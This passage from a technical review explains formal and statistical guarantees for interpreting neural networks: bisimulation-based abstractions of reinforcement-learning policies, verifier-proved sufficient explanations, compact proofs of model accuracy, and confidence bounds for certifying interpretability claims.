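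Calculating the distance requires knowing the transition probabilities, and it is intractable in practice when states are continuous, like the position and speed of a car. Delgrange and colleagues avoid the calculation by learning a small model and measuring its errors.

### A learned model and its losses

The method records the behaviour of a network that has already learned a task in an unknown environment, then trains a variational autoencoder on the recordings. This second network compresses its input into a short code from which it can approximately reconstruct the input. Each state s has a code φ(s) of 9 to 16 bits, and states with the same code form a group. The autoencoder also learns the reward for each action in each group, the transition probabilities between groups, and a distilled policy, which imitates the original network but chooses its actions from the code alone. If the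 actions are continuous, the autoencoder replaces them with a small set of discrete ones.

The result is a finite MDP with at most 65,536 states, small enough for a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, such as the distilled policy's chance of reaching a failure state. During training, the autoencoder tends to give almost every state the same code. On Cart Pole, it used only two codes until the researchers sampled transitions from rarely used codes more often.

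Two losses measure how far the small model is from the real environment. With R̄ and P̄ for the model's rewards and probabilities, they are

L_R = average of | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) |

L_P = average of ½ · sum over G of | P(G | s, a) − P̄(G | φ(s), a) |

The transition loss L_P lies between 0 and 1. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following the distilled policy, and Q̄ the model's prediction of it. The bound is

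average of | Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a) | ≤ (L_R + γ · K · L_P) / (1 − γ)

K limits how much a wrong transition can matter. K is at most the size of the largest reward in the model divided by 1 − γ, and it can be smaller if all the groups have similar rewards and transitions. A similar formula bounds the average bisimulation distance between a state and its group, which is small when both losses are small. For the discounted probability of reaching some target, the average error is at most γL_P/(1 − γ).

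The proofs make three assumptions. Under any policy, the agent must keep returning to the same set of states, which holds for tasks that restart after each attempt. Rewards must lie between −½ and ½, which usually requires only rescaling. A group must not contain states with different labels, such as "safe" and "failed". The researchers guarantee this by reserving some bits of the code for the labels.

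### What the bound gives in numbers

Suppose that the reward loss is 0.01 and the transition loss is 0.02. Rewards have a size of at most ½, so K is at most 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 for a discount of 0.9 and 50 for a discount of 0.99. With these values of K, the bounds are

γ = 0.9: (0.01 + 0.9 × 5 × 0.02) / 0.1 = 1.0

γ = 0.99: (0.01 + 0.99 × 50 × 0.02) / 0.01 = 100

At a discount of 0.9, values lie between −5 and 5, so an average error of at most 1.0 is a tenth of the range. At 0.99, values lie between −50 and 50. No two values can differ by more than 100, so the bound at this discount gives no information.

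The same small model can therefore have a useful guarantee for short-term consequences but not for long-term ones. The factor 1 − γ appears twice in the bound because a wrong transition can happen at every step and can affect all later rewards. The error in the probability of reaching a target is at most 0.18 at the lower discount. At the higher one the bound is 1.98, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

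### Estimating the losses from samples

Since the environment is unknown, Delgrange and colleagues estimate the losses by running the distilled policy. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, they record

| r − R̄(φ(s), a) | for the reward loss

1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a) for the transition loss

and average over all steps. They show that about 33,400 steps are enough for both averages to be within 0.01 of the quantities they estimate, with a probability of at least 99.5%. To keep the sampling error in the value bound below 0.1 with the same confidence, one would need about a million steps at a discount of 0.9 and 8.5 billion at 0.99, with K at its maximum. These numbers come from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form requires independent samples. Successive steps of a single run are not independent, so a careful user would take samples from separate runs or far apart in time.

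The transition estimate is also pessimistic, because it measures an upper bound on L_P. Suppose an action leads to each of two groups half the time, and the model has learned this perfectly. The true loss is 0, but the model gives a probability of 0.5 to whichever group the agent reaches, so the estimate is 0.5.

The researchers distilled policies for five standard control tasks, including Cart Pole, Mountain Car and landing a spacecraft, and trained five autoencoders on each. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the original networks. The estimated reward loss stayed low, but the estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most cases. With a transition loss of 0.2, no reward loss, a discount of 0.9 and the largest possible K, the error in value can be as large as 9 on a range of 10. The true losses may be much lower, particularly where the model's transitions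 are very random. But these estimates were too high for a useful guarantee unless K was also small.

### What the guarantee covers

Delgrange and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the distilled policy, not for the network it came from. Equal rewards wouldn't extend the guarantees to that network, because policies that earn the same reward can act differently. The Cart Pole agents, for example, succeeded equally often but moved the cart differently. To draw conclusions about the original network, one would also have to compare the two policies' actions in the states it visits.

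The bound on the error is an average over the states that the distilled policy visits, so it can be small even if the model is badly wrong about a rare state. For two particular states with the same code, the limit on their difference in value is the average bound multiplied by

1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)

where ξ(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s. If each state accounts for one step in 1,000, the multiplier is 2,000. When states are continuous, an exact state usually has a probability of zero, and the limit is infinite. This is a serious weakness for safety, since the failures that matter most are often rare.

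The guarantee also covers only outcomes, not how the network chooses its actions, because the definition of policy-relative bisimulation uses rewards, transitions and the policy, but not weights or activations. Two networks that choose the same actions in every state that can occur therefore have the same valid groupings, even if they rely on different features.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, remove the gap between the network and the distilled policy for agents still in training. They train the policy directly on the learned groups, so the guarantee applies to the policy people will use. They divide a large environment into rooms, train policies for leaving each room in every direction, and use a known map to choose between these policies. They prove that if the losses in the separate rooms are small, the predictions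 for the whole environment stay accurate. In a grid world and a version of the video game Doom, the predicted values were close to the observed ones. The method doesn't help an auditor explain an existing network.

### Weaker conditions

Recent work relaxes bisimulation in several ways. Ordinary bisimulation compares the same action in both states, which can separate states that differ only in which action plays a given role. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" is a command to the right leg when the left one is on the ground, and to the left leg when the right one is. His method can match these two commands. He also proves a bound with two separate sources of error:

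error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures the error that the simplification itself introduces. Separating the two helps to diagnose a bad prediction, since only the abstraction error requires better groups. However, the bound applies to optimal values, not to the values of a given network's policy.

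A grouping can also fail because the next group depends on how the agent entered the current one. An agent that enters a large room through the north door may be next to one exit and far from another. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) allows for this by making each transition depend on the previous group as well as the current one. Its condition, which extends bisimulation, requires that an agent in the original environment can make each likely transition between groups with high probability and in a few steps. This guarantees that good plans in the small model lead to nearly optimal behaviour. The condition is too weak for an explanation because it concerns what an agent could do, not what a particular network does.

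The most relevant relaxation for explanations gives more weight to the states that a policy visits often. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the average errors in rewards (E_R) and transitions (E_P) with these weights. They prove that the value lost by planning with the groups is at most

sum over two policies of (E_R + ½ · γ · V_max · E_P) / (1 − γ)

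where V_max is the largest possible value. The two policies are the optimal one and the one that looks optimal in the smaller MDP, so the errors must be small in the states that either of them visits. Unlike the bound for approximate bisimulations by Abel and colleagues, this one doesn't grow with the number of states. With 100 states, a discount of 0.95, rewards up to 1 and errors of 0.001, the older bound is about 1,500 and the new one is 0.42, where the largest possible value is 20. The two papers don't measure errors in quite the same way, but that can't account for most of the difference.

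The weights also make the grouping depend on the policy. Mustakim and Lehnert describe an agent that starts far along a corridor and moves left until it reaches a goal. Two groups are enough, one for the goal and one for every other position, because the small model is badly wrong only next to the goal, where the agent spends a single step. If the agent always moved right, it would never reach the goal, and one group would be enough.

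This dependence is a drawback for someone who wants to simplify the environment once for all agents, but it suits an explanation of one agent. However, the groups lose information about timing. In the corridor, a reader learns that the agent keeps moving left and eventually arrives, but in the small model its chance of arriving is the same at every step, whether it has one step left or a hundred. The groups may also stop working if the agent starts somewhere else. For this case, Mustakim and Lehnert add a term to their bound that measures how much the small model changes between the old and new starting states.

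## Proving and certifying claims about a network

The guarantees for grouped states concern what an agent does in its environment, while others concern the network itself or an explanation of it. Some of these are proofs that hold for every input in a stated range. For large networks, researchers can usually only test a sample and put a valid bound on the sampling error.

### Features that provably fix a prediction

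Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, explain a classifier's decision about an image x with a set S of pixels. The set is a sufficient explanation if

class of f(x′) = class of f(x)

for every image x′ that has the same values as x in S and differs from x by at most ε in every other pixel.

A proof of this kind has to cover every combination of values in the range, not just those that occur in the data, so correlations in the data can't make an irrelevant feature look sufficient.

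The standard algorithm starts with all the pixels in S and tries to remove them one at a time. At each step a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, checks whether the remaining pixels still fix the class. The algorithm stops when it can't remove any more pixels. Every pixel needs a check, and each check is an NP-complete problem, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

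Bassan and colleagues run the checks on a smaller network. They compute the range of values that each hidden neuron can take on the allowed inputs. They then remove groups of similar neurons and add the range of their possible contributions to the next layer. Each layer of the smaller network therefore produces ranges that contain the original network's values, and the last layer produces a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for any other class, S is sufficient in the original network too.

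A simplified example from the paper has three input features, with values 0, 1 and 1, and three hidden neurons:

score of class 1 = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃

score of class 2 = h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃ + 10

The hidden values are 3, 3 and 6, so the scores are 15 and 46 and the network predicts class 2. Now suppose the features outside S can take any value from 0 to 1. A proof that merges neurons uses only their combined range. If all three hidden values lie between 3 and 7, for instance, the score of class 1 lies between 4 × 3 and 4 × 7.

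| Features in S | Neurons merged | Class 1 | Class 2 | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | None | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Succeeds |
| 2 and 3 | All three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Succeeds |
| Only 3 | All three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Fails |
| Only 3 | First two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Succeeds |

The third row shows that a failed proof may be caused by the merging. When a proof fails, the algorithm looks for an input on which the small network's ranges overlap and runs the original network on it. If the class changes, the feature has to stay in S. Otherwise the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% each time. In the worst case it ends up with the original network, so the final explanation is the same as the standard algorithm's.

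### Sizes, running times and the radius

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits (784 pixels), small photographs and traffic signs (1,024 pixels each). The table gives the average time to finish an explanation, and its average size if the algorithm had to stop early, after 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for photographs and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Images | Time: standard | Time: merging | Pixels at time limit: standard | Pixels at time limit: merging |
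|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| Photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Anchors, an older method that tests sufficiency by sampling, took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs.

The explanations are proved "sufficient" only for small changes to the other pixels. The radius ε was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for photographs, while pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, so the proof does not apply when the other pixels are covered. If no change within the radius can alter the class of an image, its minimal explanation contains no pixels. The average explanation for a digit shrank from 219 pixels to 59 when the radius fell from 0.012 to 0.007. An explanation's size therefore depends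 on how robust the classifier is near that image as well as on which pixels matter.

An image can also have several minimal explanations. For images of digits, removing the least sensitive pixels first left 153 pixels on average, while going through the pixels in order left 231. Finding the smallest explanation is even harder, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes an efficient exact method for general networks as unlikely.

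Newer methods are faster. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require choosing an order, and it produces smaller explanations in less time than an earlier verifier-based method. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks. But all methods of this kind depend on verifiers, which still can't handle the largest current networks.

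### Proofs about internal features

Verifiers can also check explanations of a network's internal parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs or of replacement values for the parts outside the circuit.

For language models, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They look for the smallest δ for which they can prove that

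| MLP(h) − transcoder(h) | ≤ δ in every coordinate

for all activations h in some region. They had found that replacing one word with a synonym could change which features were active. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap between the autoencoder's 20 strongest features before and after the change was so low that only about 8 or 9 features stayed the same. Some of that change may be real, since GPT-2 itself changed its next word for 21% of such edits.

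Ladner and Althoff lowered the bound by about 90% by training one layer's autoencoder to keep the provable error small. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20. The region consists of all mixtures of the activations they recorded for various paraphrases, so the activations for a paraphrase they didn't try may fall outside it. They also verify each layer separately and can't yet prove anything about the whole model.

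### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

A good explanation should make it easier to prove that a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The explanation is that the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the number it attends to.

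Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its accuracy without an explanation. A compact proof replaces most of these runs with reasoning. It has two parts, a program that computes a bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that this bound can't exceed the true accuracy. The program uses the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out, so a false explanation can make the bound too low but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

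| Proof | Accuracy proved, average | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. This takes about four million times less computation than brute force. The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention increases with the size of a number.

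Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by both the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. Both are needed, because brute force gives a perfect bound without any understanding, and a bound of 0% needs no proof. Among proofs that describe the attention by a single direction, the bound was usually higher when that direction was more dominant in the network. So bounds reflect faithfulness, but the last two rows of the table show that they also depend on the skill of whoever writes the proof.

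Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such proofs to compare two explanations of 100 networks with one hidden layer, which they trained to combine two permutations of five objects. For each explanation, their program builds an ideal network that follows it exactly. The program then compares the ideal network's lead for the right answer with the most that the real network's outputs could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the reduction is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the reduction could be 6, the program counts the real network's answer as wrong.

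The newer explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in 0.75 seconds on average compared with 2.20 for brute force. For about half of the networks the bound was close to 0%, and many of these did not work as the explanation describes. The older explanation never gave a bound above 0%. Interventions had not exposed its weakness, since they gave similar results on a network for which the older explanation can't be true.

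Wu and colleagues warn that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a better proof might give a tighter bound. A tight bound is also limited evidence for an explanation, because the theorem is about accuracy, and the explanation can therefore leave out any part of the network that is too weak to change the answer.

### Errors that multiply from layer to layer

Compact proofs have not scaled beyond toy networks, mainly because of the worst-case assumptions. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of four matrices separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became worthless. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula that shows how this happens in deeper networks:

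error after this layer ≤ K · (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound on the total error after ten layers is 102. In a real network, many of the errors would cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason for it.

Another obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. The same paper shows how to build a proof from the features of a crosscoder. Much of the error arises when several features feed the same neuron. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's input from features on average. A training penalty raised this to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by 20%. The proof can give a useful bound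 for a single MLP layer but not yet for a whole model.

### A confidence bound for 95 successes in 100 trials

For networks that are too large for proofs, the alternative is to bound the sampling error of a test. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the result of 95 out of 100 randomly chosen interchange interventions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true success rate is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, within

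√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured rate. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69/200) = 0.136, so the true rate is at least 81.4%. An exact calculation for yes-or-no results gives a better limit of 88.7%. To get the Hoeffding margin down to one percentage point, one would need about 18,400 trials.

Both limits assume that the experimenter fixed the number of trials at 100 in advance. Someone who checks the score after every trial and stops when it looks good will overstate the score. Asiaee allows for this with bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. One simple way to get such bounds is to divide the 5% error probability, δ, among the sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). At n = 100 the margin grows to 0.259, and the lower limit falls to 69.1%.

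A method based on betting recovers most of the loss. For every candidate rate m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the true rate is higher. After each trial, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(result − m)

where the result is 1 or 0 and λ is the size of the bet. If m is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. So if the gambler does reach 20 dollars, one can reject m. With a constant λ of 0.5 and m = 0.85, a success multiplies the money by 1.075 and a failure by 0.575. After 95 successes and 5 failures the gambler has about 60 dollars, which rules out 85%. The same calculation rules out every rate up to about 87%, however often the experimenter looked at the results. Asiaee's version adjusts the bets along the way and bounds the rate from both sides.

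### Choosing tests along the way

An experimenter who sees a failure will want to try similar cases, but this biases the average failure rate. Asiaee corrects the bias with weights. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the tests the claim is about, and the experimenter reserves 30% of the trials for it and draws the other 70% from the original mix. It then makes up 0.7 × 10% + 30% = 37% of the trials. If the explanation always fails on this kind and never on others, the unweighted average gives a failure rate of 37%. Weighting each of these trials by 10/37 restores the correct 10%.

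In practice, being able to stop early reduced the number of trials more than choosing which tests to run. Asiaee simplified a digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then compared the two networks after swapping each remaining unit with a probability of 10%. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 trials to certify agreement of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141. When the trials focused on likely failures, the betting method needed 131. Ordinary random sampling also needed the fewest trials to show that an explanation was bad, with a median of 88 compared with 118 for the best adaptive method.

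He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove how few trials any such method can use. To certify a claim with error probability α, one needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D

trials, where D measures how much a trial reveals about the difference between the network and the most similar one for which the claim is false. For the claim that a success rate p exceeds c,

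D = p · ln(p/c) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − c))

With α = 0.05 and c = 90%, the minimum is 42 trials if the true rate is 99%, so Asiaee's 64 looks efficient in that case. The minimum rises to 179 trials if the true rate is 95%, and to about 5,200 if it is 91%.

If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens when the experimenter can observe only outputs and two networks with different mechanisms always give the same outputs. The method is practical for language models when the experimenter can intervene inside them. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and 89% of the claims took about as many trials as predicted.

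A certificate applies only to the score and the kinds of test that the experimenter specified. When Asiaee swapped units with a probability of 50% instead of 10%, the best simplified classifier's agreement fell from 99% to 69%. Someone who tries 20 explanations and reports the best also has to correct for this selection, for example by using an error probability of 0.25% for each instead of 5%. A certified score can still come from a spurious match, like those for the nonsense addition algorithms in Llama 3.1 8B.

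### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | Inputs covered | Cost in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanation | The chosen features fix the class | All inputs within a small distance of one input | 2 minutes to 3 hours per image |
| Compact proof | Accuracy is at least b | All inputs to a toy network | Little computation, but a proof by hand for each kind of network |
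| Confidence bound | The average score is at least b, with 95% confidence | The distribution that the tests came from | Tens to thousands of trials |

The methods differ most in how they treat rare failures. If an explanation fails on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. A compact proof accounts for every failure but may not show where they are. The cubic proof does not establish whether the network is right on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, although the network is right on nearly all of them. A sufficient explanation rules out any change of class, but only very close to a single input.
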